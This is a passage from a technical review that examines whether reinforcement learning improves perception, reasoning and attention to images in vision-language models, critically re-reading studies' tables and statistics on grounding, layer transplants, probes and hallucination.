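| VL-Rethinker | None | 38.9 → 41.1 | 33.2 → 35.7 |
| R1-ShareVL | None | 38.9 → 42.1 | 33.2 → 35.4 |
| R1-Onevision | With images | 36.7 → 35.9 | 29.8 → 32.0 |
| Vision-R1 | With images | 35.2 → 48.6 | 26.8 → 36.0 |
| ReVisual-R1 | Text only | 62.3 → 63.8 | 39.2 → 45.8 |
| OVR | Text only | 66.2 → 70.4 | 38.7 → 43.7 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves perception when a strong text-only cold start has already taught the model to reason. ReVisual-R1 fits this well, gaining 6.6 points on diagrams and 1.5 on text. OVR gains nearly the same amount on diagrams (5.0 points) as on text (4.2), so its improvement could come almost entirely from reasoning.

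On the perception probes, every model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original model. Text-only fine-tuning also raised the scores. The gains varied by type of fact. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Fact asked about | Original model | VL-Rethinker (RL only) | ReVisual-R1 after text-only cold start | ReVisual-R1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed length | 86.6 | 86.9 | 81.7 | 88.1 |
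| Printed angle | 68.1 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 87.8 |
| Parallel lines | 49.0 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Points on one line | 59.5 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Points on one circle | 65.6 | 81.7 | 67.8 | 77.2 |

The researchers suggest that text-only training helps partly because the model learns to reconsider its first impression. They counted phrases such as "Wait" and "But wait" in the responses of two text-trained models. These phrases were more common in answers that training had corrected than in answers that were already right before training. This correlation is weak evidence that reconsidering caused the improvement, since a model may use these phrases more on harder probes, which are also the ones where it had room to improve.

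A model that knows more geometry can also get some probes right by deduction, without seeing the diagram any better. In one published example, the response decides which three points lie on a line partly by considering which arrangement is typical in problems about circles. Running the probes with blank diagrams would show how much deduction contributes.

After reinforcement learning, multimodal-specific errors made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Chung and colleagues interpret this as a failure to coordinate perception and reasoning. Part of the growth is automatic, though, because an error counts as multimodal-specific only if the model passes the problem's probes and solves its text version. As models improve at both, more of their remaining errors meet these conditions.

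Reinforcement learning also made answers more consistent when the researchers rotated, flipped or relabelled a diagram or added irrelevant lines. The original model gave the same answer to two versions of a problem 31.0% of the time, compared with 37.3% for VL-Rethinker and 41.3% for R1-ShareVL. Fine-tuning with images lowered this rate to 24.0% in R1-Onevision and 21.1% in Vision-R1, before reinforcement learning raised it again.

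Chung and colleagues caution that the released models differ in data and settings as well as training method. MathLens takes its problems from FormalGeo-7K, a collection that includes Geometry3K, so some models may also have been trained on the same problems with different diagrams.

### A null result from 50 problems

In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about perception. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K with rewards for correct answers and format, then examined what the models wrote about 50 problems from MathVista. They compared the original and trained models with McNemar's test, which ignores problems where both models perceive the image correctly or both fail, and checks whether the rest split between the two models more unevenly than coin flips would.

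Only six problems remained for each model. They split 5 to 1 for Qwen2-VL (p = 0.22) and 4 to 2 for Qwen2.5-VL (p = 0.69). The researchers conclude that this kind of training does not effectively improve perception.

With only six problems, the test was unlikely to detect an improvement. Only a 6–0 split would be significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.03). If training improved perception in five out of every six problems where it changed anything, six such problems would split 6–0 with probability (5/6)⁶, or 33%, so the test would miss this large effect two times out of three.

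Both splits probably favour the trained model. The paper lists the two counts in the same order as for the researchers' own method, which adds a reward for accurate descriptions, and they describe that method's 10 to 2 split (p = 0.04) as an improvement. If the order means the same thing in each case, ordinary training produced a net gain of four problems out of 50 in the older model (8 percentage points) and two in the newer one (4 points). Gains of that size would matter if they were real, but the sample is too small to tell.

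Xiao and colleagues also classified the trained models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-VL, perception errors caused 78% of the 50 wrong answers they examined from MathVista and 76% of the 25 from MathVerse. For Qwen2-VL, the shares were 72% and 68%. These figures show that perception remains a bottleneck after training, but not whether training improved it. If training cut a model's perception errors from 60 to 45 and its reasoning errors from 40 to 15, the share of perception errors would rise from 60% to 75%, even though the model made a quarter fewer of them.

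### Reading a value and finding a point

Ye and colleagues split perception into smaller steps, which they tested with three tasks. In cued readout, the plot marks the point. In find-and-bind, the question names the point but the plot doesn't mark it. The third task asks for a value from a table and gives the header. The table below shows the share of counterfactual pairs solved before training on Geometry3K with real images, and the gain in percentage points after training. The 3-billion-parameter results are averages of three runs, and the 7-billion-parameter results come from a single run.

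| Task | Pairs | 3B untrained | 3B gain | 7B untrained | 7B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued readout | 300 | 32.0% | +14.3 | 67.3% | +3.0 |
| Find-and-bind | 600 | 45.5% | +1.8 | 76.8% | +3.5 |
| Table lookup | 300 | 86.7% | +1.9 | 99.3% | 0.0 |

The smaller model got much better at reading a marked value but hardly better at locating a named point. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to treat any change in find-and-bind of under five points in either direction as negligible. The 90% interval for the measured change, −0.3 to 4.0 points, falls entirely within that range.

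The untrained model did worse on cued readout, supposedly the easier task, so cued readout had more room for improvement. The two tasks also use differently drawn plots, which may explain some of the difference in gains.

In the larger model, find-and-bind improved by 3.5 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8), and by 3.8 points on 600 newly generated pairs. Cued readout improved almost as much, but its interval, from −0.7 to 6.7, includes zero. These results don't establish that the larger model learned to locate points instead of reading values. The clearest difference between the sizes is that only the smaller model made a large gain in cued readout, perhaps because the larger model could already read two thirds of the pairs.

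Ordinary training on ViRL39K also helped the smaller model with discovery, where the question only describes the point. Its accuracy on 20-point scenes rose from 24.5% to 33.0%. But when it was asked only for the label of the described point, its accuracy went from 63.0% to 61.0%. It was no better at working out which point the question meant, so the gain probably came from locating the point or reading its coordinate.

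### When training continues for longer

Those runs lasted 100 steps. Ye and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model in two separate 400-step runs, with real images throughout. At 512 questions per step, each run made nearly 100 passes through Geometry3K's 2,101 training problems. "Benchmark" is accuracy on Geometry3K's test questions, and "grounding" is the share of find-and-bind pairs solved.

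| Step | Run 1: benchmark | Run 1: grounding | Run 2: benchmark | Run 2: grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 42.8% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 45.0% | 49.6% | 44.7% |
| 300 | 46.4% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| 400 | 43.6% | 40.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |

By step 400, benchmark accuracy had risen to about two and a half times its starting value, but grounding had fallen 4.8 and 4.2 points below the untrained model's. The 95% intervals for both declines exclude zero. The researchers call this loss "grounding corrosion".

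The benchmark score peaked at step 200, when grounding was within a point of its starting value, and then both declined. Stopping at that peak would have avoided most of the loss in grounding. Someone who compared only steps 100 and 400 of the first run could more easily miss this loss, because the benchmark scores at those steps differ by just three correct answers out of 601. Between the two steps, 137 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and grounding dropped by seven points.

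Ye and colleagues point out that, unlike the shorter runs, these used a trainable vision encoder, unfiltered questions and a reward that included format. None of these differences did visible harm in the first 100 steps, when grounding rose slightly, as it had in the shorter runs. The loss therefore seems to need long training, but the experiment can't show whether it would also occur with a frozen encoder.

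### What counts as perception?

ReVisual-R1 appears in two of the studies, with opposite results. Its vision score in the study by Li and colleagues fell from 40 to 35 during reinforcement learning. On Chung and colleagues' probes, it improved on nine of the ten types of geometric fact and stayed level on the tenth.

Both results can be correct, because the tests measure different things. Li and colleagues used MathVista's general visual questions, while the probes cover only geometry diagrams. The vision score can also fall because a model gets better at answering without the image, and we can't tell from the published tables whether that happened here. The probes don't remove answers that a model could deduce or guess, so better reasoning can raise their score even if perception doesn't improve.

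The definitions can lead to different conclusions on the parallelogram problem from Geometry3K. Suppose a model swaps the labels on two neighbouring sides, 7.2 and 4, and still gets the right perimeter, 22.4.

- In the test by Li and colleagues, it counts as a success for vision if the model gets the answer wrong with a black image.
- A probe asking which side measures 7.2 would record a failure.
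- Xiao and colleagues, who inspect the written reasoning, would presumably find a perception error.
- A counterfactual pair in the style of Ye and colleagues would depend on the question. If the twin diagram changed 7.2 to 8.2, the model could give both perimeters correctly despite the swap. It would fail if the question asked for the length of one side.

A claim that reinforcement learning "improves perception" should therefore specify which perceptual operation improves. The results so far support the claim that it improves recognition of some geometric relations and, in a small model, the reading of marked values. They provide little evidence that it improves the general ability to find things in an image.

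### Do separately trained skills combine?

A model that learns to see and to reason may still be unable to use the two abilities together. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (NeurIPS 2025) tests this with two simple tasks. In one, the model must find the total area of several shapes. In the other, it must identify the grid cell that holds the shape closest to a target. Each task has a text version and an image version, each with 4,000 training examples and 500 test questions.

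The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL on the text versions and tested it on the images. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 82% of the grid questions correctly in text and 6.2% in images. The gap was wider after supervised fine-tuning, with 99.2% correct in text and 4.8% in images.

This seems to conflict with the finding that models trained on blank images get better at visual mathematics. The likely explanation is that the models differed in how well they could already read the images. On Geometry3K, the untrained model could read many diagrams, so better reasoning could improve its answers. On the grid images, *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* reports that the text-trained models barely beat the original ones. Being able to compare distances won't help much if a model can't locate the shapes.

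Text training helped once the model also trained on images. The smaller model scored 49.6% on the grid images after reinforcement learning on images alone, and 64.4% when it trained on the text version first.

The second experiment tested whether two separately trained skills combine. The models trained on area and position questions and were then evaluated on questions that need both skills, such as finding the total area of a target and its nearest neighbour. The table gives accuracy on these combined questions.

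| Training on the separate skills | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Images, 3B | Images, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |

On text tasks, reinforcement learning produced skills that combined well, while supervised fine-tuning almost destroyed an ability the models already had. On image tasks, reinforcement learning again did better, but accuracy stayed below a third.

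Weak individual skills must explain part of the low image scores, which the paper attributes to a gap in the ability to combine skills. The smaller model found the right grid cell in only about half of the images after training on them, and it can't reliably add the areas of two shapes if it often picks the wrong shape. A cleaner measure would count only the combined questions whose two parts the model answers correctly when asked separately.

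### New solutions or more reliable ones?

All of these results measure how often a model is right, usually in a single attempt. A higher score could mean that the model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more reliably finds solutions it previously found only occasionally.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, which *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes as whether a model can solve a problem within k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

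$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose that before RL training, a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 64 attempts it would solve almost all of them, because 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ is 99.9%. If training makes it certain to solve 60 of the problems and unable to solve the other 40, its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@64 falls to 60%. The trained model is much more likely to be correct on a single attempt, even though it can solve fewer of the problems.

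*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern in text-only mathematics and coding, then repeated the test with images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Geometry3K and tested it on MathVista and MathVision. They removed the multiple-choice questions because a model given many attempts would guess the right answer. The results closely matched those for text, and the researchers concluded that the original model can solve a wider range of visual problems than the trained one.

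Lucky answers could still inflate the original model's pass@k, so the researchers read its reasoning on eight of the hardest problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The original and trained models each produced at least one correct chain of thought for seven of the eight. This small sample suggests that the original model's rare correct answers were not all lucky.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports the opposite for spatial tasks in synthetic environments, where the trained model can solve problems that the original model practically never solves, however many attempts it gets. The improvement also carried over, without further training, to MapBench and ReasonMap, two benchmarks with more realistic maps. The paper adds that the exact limit it measured in the synthetic environments doesn't apply to real-world tasks.

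No finite test can establish that a model would never find a solution. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. GRPO gives the model no information about correctness when every answer in a group is wrong, so the model must sometimes solve at least some of the training problems. To solve problems it could never solve before training, it has to practise on those and carry over what it learns.

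The two visual results are therefore compatible. In geometry, the original model can already use most of the methods, and training makes it apply them more reliably, which raises pass@1 without making new problems solvable. Spatial tasks may require a sequence of steps that the original model almost never completes, although it can perform some of them. Neither result shows whether the trained model reads the image more accurately or reasons better about what it reads, because either improvement would raise pass@k in the same way.

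## Where in the network does reinforcement learning make its changes?

Test scores don't show which parts of a model training has changed, so researchers compare the weights before and after training, swap parts between models, or examine the intermediate values the network computes. The results so far suggest that the changes are more in the language model than in the vision encoder. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the language model's middle and late layers, but their own tables don't support this.

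The language model is a stack of layers, 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 36 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and every layer updates that list in two steps. In the first, called attention, the token takes in information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. In the second, a small network processes each token separately. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called its hidden state.

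### What the layers do before training

Li and colleagues divided the 28 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model into an early third (ten layers), a mid third (nine) and a late third (nine). They first mapped what each third does in the original model.

A token-swapping experiment tested where the model uses the image. It used pairs of images that differ in one respect: the printed word, the number of objects, an object's position, or whether the object is there at all. While the model processes one image, the experiment replaces the hidden states of its visual tokens at a chosen layer with those from the other image, and the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes, the model was still taking information from the visual tokens at that depth; otherwise, the text tokens already contained the information needed. With the parallelogram, one could swap in the hidden states from a diagram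 labelled 8.2 instead of 7.2 at a middle layer and see which length the model reports.

Simple recognition depended mainly on the early layers. Reading words, locating objects and counting them depended on both the early and the mid layers.

Reasoning has no tokens of its own to swap, so the researchers tested it by skipping layers instead. They set one layer's weights to zero, which makes it pass its input on unchanged, and measured how many more mistakes the model made on two sets of text-only mathematics problems. Skipping late layers added the most mistakes.

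This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The model could write at most 128 tokens, too few for a full solution to many competition problems. A model also needs its late layers to choose the next word, so skipping them might cause mistakes on any task, not only those that need reasoning. Skipping the same layers on questions that need no reasoning would help test this.

### Comparing the weights

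The next step was to subtract one set of weights from another. For each layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)}=W^{(\ell)}_{\text{trained}}-W^{(\ell)}_{\text{base}},\qquad \|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

The norm on the left of the second formula measures the total size of the change. The singular values $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$ show how the change divides among independent directions. An update with singular values 5 and 0 has the same norm as one with 4 and 3, but the first acts in a single direction and the second in two. To compare layers, Li and colleagues plotted $\log(\sigma_i/\sigma_1)$, which drops steeply as $i$ increases when a few directions account for most of the change.

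Both the cold start and reinforcement learning changed the mid layers most, so they can be told apart by the spectrum of their updates but not by the size. In the mid and late layers, the updates from reinforcement learning were concentrated in fewer directions than those from the cold start.

Neither measure shows what a change does, because a small change in a sensitive direction can alter answers more than a large one elsewhere. The formula subtracts the original model's weights, so if the researchers used it as written for the final checkpoints, the updates they attribute to reinforcement learning also include those from the cold start.

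### Transplanting layers

Merging layers from two models directly tests the effect of changes to those layers. Li and colleagues replaced one third or two thirds of the cold-start model's layers with the corresponding layers of the finished model, without any further training. If the improvement comes from those layers, the hybrid should score higher than the cold-start model.

They did this for the three recipes from the previous section. Each cell below gives the change in the alignment score, then the change in the reasoning score, in points relative to the cold-start model.

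| Thirds taken from the finished model | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +2 / −5 | +10 / +19 | 0 / +4 |
| Mid | +3 / +2 | +6 / −4 | +4 / +5 |
| Late | +3 / −5 | +4 / +4 | +2 / +3 |
| Early and mid | +8 / 0 | +4 / +4 | +2 / +3 |
| Mid and late | +4 / +3 | +5 / +1 | +3 / +4 |
| Early and late | 0 / −5 | +11 / +12 | −5 / +7 |
| All three | +6 / 0 | +8 / +2 | +3 / +7 |

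The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from the mid and late layers, because transplanting them together raised both scores in every recipe. But transplanting the early and mid thirds did about as well. It never lowered either score, and its six changes total 21 points, compared with 20 for the mid and late thirds. Transplanting the mid and late thirds also lowered the vision score in two recipes, by five and seven points.

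The MMR1 results contradict the conclusion. The early third of its layers alone raised alignment by 10 points and reasoning by 19, while the middle and late thirds together raised alignment by 5 points and reasoning by 1.

That 19-point gain is strange because the hybrid scored 79 on text-only mathematics, while the models it came from scored 60 and 62. It can't have inherited an ability that neither of them showed, so combining layers from two checkpoints must have changed something else, perhaps how the model writes out its answers. A hybrid's score is therefore an unreliable guide to what the transplanted layers do in the finished model. Most of the other changes in the table could be due to chance if each test had about 100 questions.

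### Freezing layers

Merging can show at most that a set of layers is enough to produce an improvement. To test whether changes to those layers are necessary, Li and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen, using the OpenMMReasoner recipe. The last column averages accuracy on MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse.

| Training | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | Benchmark average |
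|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 34.0 |
| All layers trained | 33 | 29 | 34 | 33.3 |
| Early third frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 34.6 |
| Mid third frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 32.6 |
| Late third frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 33.2 |

In the table, normal training improved alignment and reasoning by eight points each. With the late third of the layers frozen, the model still gained six points in alignment and eight in reasoning. This contradicts the paper's claim that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvements and that changes to those layers are therefore necessary. With the middle third frozen, the model gained eight points in alignment and 12 in reasoning.

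Training all the layers lowered the benchmark average from 34.0 to 33.3, so there was no improvement for freezing to remove. Freezing the late third produced almost the same result.

The best evidence that the mid layers matter is that the vision score fell to 25 when they were frozen during training. But normal training had not raised this score, so the drop is damage from the altered training rather than the loss of an improvement that normal training produces.

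These runs were small, with a batch size of one, four rollouts per question and 2,000 steps, and a longer run might show a clearer difference. In these runs, no third of the network was necessary for most of the gain in alignment or reasoning. If one third can't change, training seems able to produce a similar improvement by changing the other two. If so, the improvement has no single location in the network.

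### Does the vision encoder change?

Many recipes freeze the vision encoder, so reinforcement learning can't change it. *Vision-G1* (2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-VL but trained only the language model, and Ye and colleagues froze the encoder in most of their runs. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) compared freezing the encoder with training it on two open InternVL models with 38 billion parameters each. Freezing it gave better average scores. The paper suggests that training on long chains of thought may disturb the connection between vision and language.

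Song, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, let training change the encoder and then examined the encoder separately. They built vision-language models from existing encoders and Qwen2.5 language models, then trained them further on 20,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They trained one version to imitate the preferred responses and the other with DPO.

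The researchers then detached the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With one encoder, accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO also did better when a small network labelled what each patch of an image shows. This may be because, for questions about one part of a picture, the gradients from DPO were stronger in the relevant region, while those from supervised fine-tuning were more scattered.

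DPO doesn't sample new answers or check them, so it is a poor stand-in for RLVR. Song and colleagues therefore also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GRPO scored 53.9% on ImageNet, compared with 52.0% for supervised fine-tuning, and led by 1.8 points on labelling patches. They used a codebase designed for tasks in which the model draws boxes around objects. A reward for accurate boxes puts more direct pressure on the encoder than a reward for the right perimeter.

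These comparisons don't include the encoder as it was just before this last stage of training. GRPO may have improved it, or supervised fine-tuning may have damaged it while GRPO left it unchanged. The second would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's earlier abilities.

The evidence for a real improvement is stronger for DPO. When the researchers used more training data, ImageNet accuracy rose with DPO but not with supervised fine-tuning. They also connected several encoders to a new language model and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks. The model scored 52.4 with an original encoder, 54.6 with the same encoder after supervised fine-tuning and 55.6 after DPO. The two methods differ by only one point, and most of the gain over the original encoder can't be credited to DPO because both trained encoders had also been through about three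 million ordinary instruction examples.

### What a probe can read from the hidden states

A probe classifier is a small network trained to predict a fact about an image, such as how many boxes it shows, from the activations at one point in a model. The model stays fixed during this training. If the probe predicts accurately on new images, the fact can be decoded from the activations at that point.

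Ziqian Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, used probes to follow Qwen2.5-VL-3B through reinforcement learning. They trained it as an agent, which acts over several turns and sees a new image after each one. There were four environments:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes.
- In EzPoints, it combines two playing cards into a sum or product of 12.
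- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets.
- In Navigation, it searches simulated rooms for an object.

The agents' success rate rose from 16% to 78% in FrozenLake and from 13% to 80% in Sokoban. They also improved by up to about 11 points on simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a grid contains. Supervised fine-tuning on expert play did not produce this second improvement.

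The researchers repeated the FrozenLake experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained new probes at 11 checkpoints, on the output of the vision encoder, on layer 17 (about halfway up) and on layer 35 (the last). The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

| Model and environment | Vision encoder | Layer 17 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FrozenLake | between 65.6 and 68.9 | 80.6 → 91.7 | 80.6 → 85.6 |
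| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Sokoban | between 20.7 and 23.6 | 47.9 → 63.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, FrozenLake | 72.2 → 71.1 | 78.9 → 85.0 | 88.9 → 91.7 |

The language model's hidden states became easier to decode, but the encoder's output did not. Most of this improvement came by the third checkpoint after the start, about 45 steps into the 150-step training run.

The flat probe results are limited evidence that reinforcement learning leaves the encoder unchanged. In Sokoban, the probe's accuracy on the encoder was close to the 14% expected from guessing among the seven possible counts, so it might have missed an improvement. In EzPoints, it scored between 98% and 100% throughout, which left little room for improvement. FrozenLake is a better test, but as Ziqian Zhang and colleagues point out, an encoder's features can change even if the probe's accuracy doesn't.

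The table also shows that a probe measures how easily a classifier can extract information, rather than how much is present. The language model gets all its information about a particular image from the encoder, yet the probe did better on the language model's layers from the start. The encoder's output must therefore already contain the number of boxes, in a form that this small classifier can't extract. The rise in layer 17 means that the language model has learned to make the count easier to extract.

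A fact can be easy to decode from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use it to answer questions. In FrozenLake, a probe on the original model's last layer counted the holes correctly in 80.6% of images, but the model answered only 28.9% of these questions correctly. Some of the gap arises because the probe was trained to count holes and the model was not. Testing whether the model uses a fact requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes, as in the token swaps. Li and colleagues ran those swaps only on the original model, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning changed how it uses the visual tokens.

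These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, who compared the encoder after GRPO with the encoder after supervised fine-tuning, not with the encoder before training.

### More attention to the image, or less?

Studies of attention seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases attention to the image, as did Ziqian Zhang and colleagues. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Chengzhi Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models attend less to the image than the ordinary models they came from. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same on 300 photographs. The last two papers link this decline to hallucination.

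Part of the conflict arises because attention weights add up to 1, so every token the model writes shares a fixed total with the image. *Look on Demand* (2026) calls this dilution. Suppose the parallelogram diagram takes up 160 visual tokens and the question 40 text tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly. The image receives 80% of the attention when the response begins, 40% after 200 tokens and 16% after 800, even though the model still gives each image token as much weight as each text token.

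Real models show a similar decline. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then falls steadily, while attention to the model's own text rises. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) also reports that long chains of thought draw attention away from visual tokens.

Whether a measure corrects for dilution depends on how it is normalised. Let $S$ be the share of attention that goes to the image, $V$ the number of visual tokens and $N$ the number of all tokens. Three measures are in use:

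$$\text{total}=S,\qquad \text{average per visual token}=\frac{S}{V},\qquad \text{relative attention}=\frac{S/V}{1/N}=\frac{S}{V/N}.$$

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the total, while Li and colleagues use the average per visual token. For the same image, the two differ only by the constant factor $V$, so choosing one over the other can't change which of two models scores higher. Neither measure corrects for text length.

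Ziqian Zhang and colleagues use relative attention, which accounts for response length by dividing the image's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. When attention is spread evenly across all tokens, this ratio stays at 1 however long the response gets.

The studies also differ in which models they compare.

| Study | Comparison | Responses | Corrected for length? | Attention to the image |
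|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chengzhi Liu and colleagues | Reasoning model with ordinary Qwen2.5-VL | Longer in the reasoning model | No correction reported | Lower |
| Li and colleagues | After reinforcement learning with after the cold start | Chains of thought in both | No | Higher in mid and late layers |
| Ziqian Zhang and colleagues | Checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run | Short answers | Yes | Slightly higher |

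The different baselines alone could explain why the first two rows disagree. If the image's share of attention fell from 25% to 15% during the cold start and then rose to 18% during reinforcement learning, it would end up lower than in the original model but higher than in the cold-start model.

But a cold start doesn't always lower attention to the image. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (2026) found almost the same attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in R1-OneVision, which had a cold start with images. A text-only cold start clearly increased it. Fang and colleagues found a substantial reduction in a set of models that included R1-OneVision, so the result also seems to depend on how attention is measured.

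Response length probably explains much of the lower attention to the image. Chengzhi Liu and colleagues lengthened one reasoning model's responses by adding to its hidden states the average difference between those of long and short responses. The model's attention to the image fell further. Its weights didn't change, so training can't have caused this drop, but the added vector could also have affected attention in ways unrelated to length.

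Response length might also have affected the result of Li and colleagues. If the finished model wrote shorter responses than the cold-start model, its attention to the image would rise simply because there was less text to attend to. That effect should appear in every layer, though, and they found hardly any change in the early ones. A cleaner test would be to give both models the same image and written response, then compare their attention at each word.

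Reinforcement learning by itself seems to change attention only a little. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026) says that standard RLVR often keeps the original model's attention pattern with little refinement. *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* places ThinkLite-VL and MM-Eureka, two models trained with reinforcement learning and no cold start, in the same low-attention group as the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

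Figures from Ziqian Zhang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the size of the shift. During training, relative attention rose from 0.340 to 0.358 for image tokens and fell from 2.698 to 2.660 for text tokens. Relative attention must average 1 across all tokens, so image tokens made up about 72% of the input. The image's share of the attention therefore rose from 24.5% (0.72 × 0.340) to 25.8%.

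Even a large shift in attention would not show how much a model uses the image. An attention weight shows how much one token takes from another, but not what information it takes or whether the answer depends on it. The model can also use information from the image indirectly. Once it has written that the sides in a diagram are 7.2 and 4, it can add them by attending to its own words. Attention to the diagram may then fall to almost nothing, even though the answer depends entirely on the diagram.

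### Adding attention by hand

An intervention can test whether attention to the image affects the answers. Ziqian Zhang and colleagues took the untrained model and added a constant $\lambda$ to the score of every image token just before the network converts scores into attention weights. This multiplies the ratio of image attention to other attention by $e^\lambda$:

$$\frac{S'}{1-S'}=e^{\lambda}\,\frac{S}{1-S}.$$

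No weights change, and the image contains no more information than before. The table gives accuracy in percent on the questions about single images.

| Where the bias applies | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 28.9 | 82.2 | 25.0 | 78.8 |
| Image tokens, later layers | 33.9 | 83.3 | 27.9 | 80.5 |
| Image tokens, earlier layers | 31.7 | 81.7 | 26.4 | 79.0 |
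| Image tokens, all layers | 33.9 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 80.6 |
| Text tokens, later layers | 23.3 | 77.8 | 24.3 | 78.8 |

Biasing attention towards the image in the later layers helped in all four environments, while biasing it towards the text helped in none. This is better evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy, because the researchers changed only the attention. It supports their view that the untrained model underuses visual information it already has.

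In the first three environments, the gains amount to only nine, two and four more correct answers, on test sets of 180, 180 and 140 images. The advantage of the later layers over the earlier ones is also small, at four, three and two answers.

The bias also changes attention much more than reinforcement learning did. The smallest nonzero value the researchers tried, $\lambda=0.25$, would raise the image's share of attention from 24.5% to about 29% in the layers where it applies, compared with the 25.8% that training produced. In a second version, they let the model learn $\lambda$ from example questions. In Sokoban, that raised relative attention from 0.411 to 0.632, about 12 times the increase reported for reinforcement learning. The accuracy gains from a strong bias towards the image therefore don't establish that the much weaker shift during training also improved accuracy.

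Another result suggests that most of the improvement from training doesn't come from correcting this lack of attention. In FrozenLake, the fixed bias added 5.0 points to the untrained model's accuracy, and it still added 3.9 to 7.8 points to the accuracy of the reinforcement learning checkpoints. If training had mainly corrected the same problem, the bias should have added less to those checkpoints.

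## Does reinforcement learning make models hallucinate more?

Whether reinforcement learning increases hallucination depends on the training recipe. Released reasoning models often do worse than their base models on hallucination tests, especially if they had a cold start, and long responses account for some of the decline. There is little controlled evidence that reinforcement learning alone makes a vision-language model describe more things that are not there when its responses stay short. The clearer harm is that models stop declining to answer unanswerable questions, but the direct evidence for that comes from text-only models.

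### Reasoning models and their base models

Chengzhi Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their base models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They used five benchmarks that test perception more than reasoning: MMVP, MMEval-Pro, VMCBench, Bingo and MMHalBench. All eight reasoning models did worse overall than their base models. When the researchers grouped the models by training method on four benchmarks, the base model did best, followed by models trained with reinforcement learning alone, then models given a cold start before reinforcement learning.

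This ranking compares public checkpoints, which also differ in training data, settings and response length. Three of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a lower score on them means more wrong answers, but not necessarily more hallucinations.

The researchers built RH-Bench to measure reasoning and perception together. It has 500 reasoning questions from MathVision, MathVista, MMMU and ScienceQA, and 500 perception questions from MMHalBench, MMVP, HallusionBench and VMCBench. GPT-4o grades open-ended perception answers from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. The table gives accuracy in percent, response length in tokens and training data in thousands of examples.

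| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Length on perception | Reasoning accuracy | Perception / reasoning data | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-R1-3B | RL | 48.7 | 122 | 43.8 | 65 / 40 | 0.46 |
| Curr-ReFT-3B | Cold start, RL | 50.6 | 134 | 42.5 | 6 / 3 | 0.47 |
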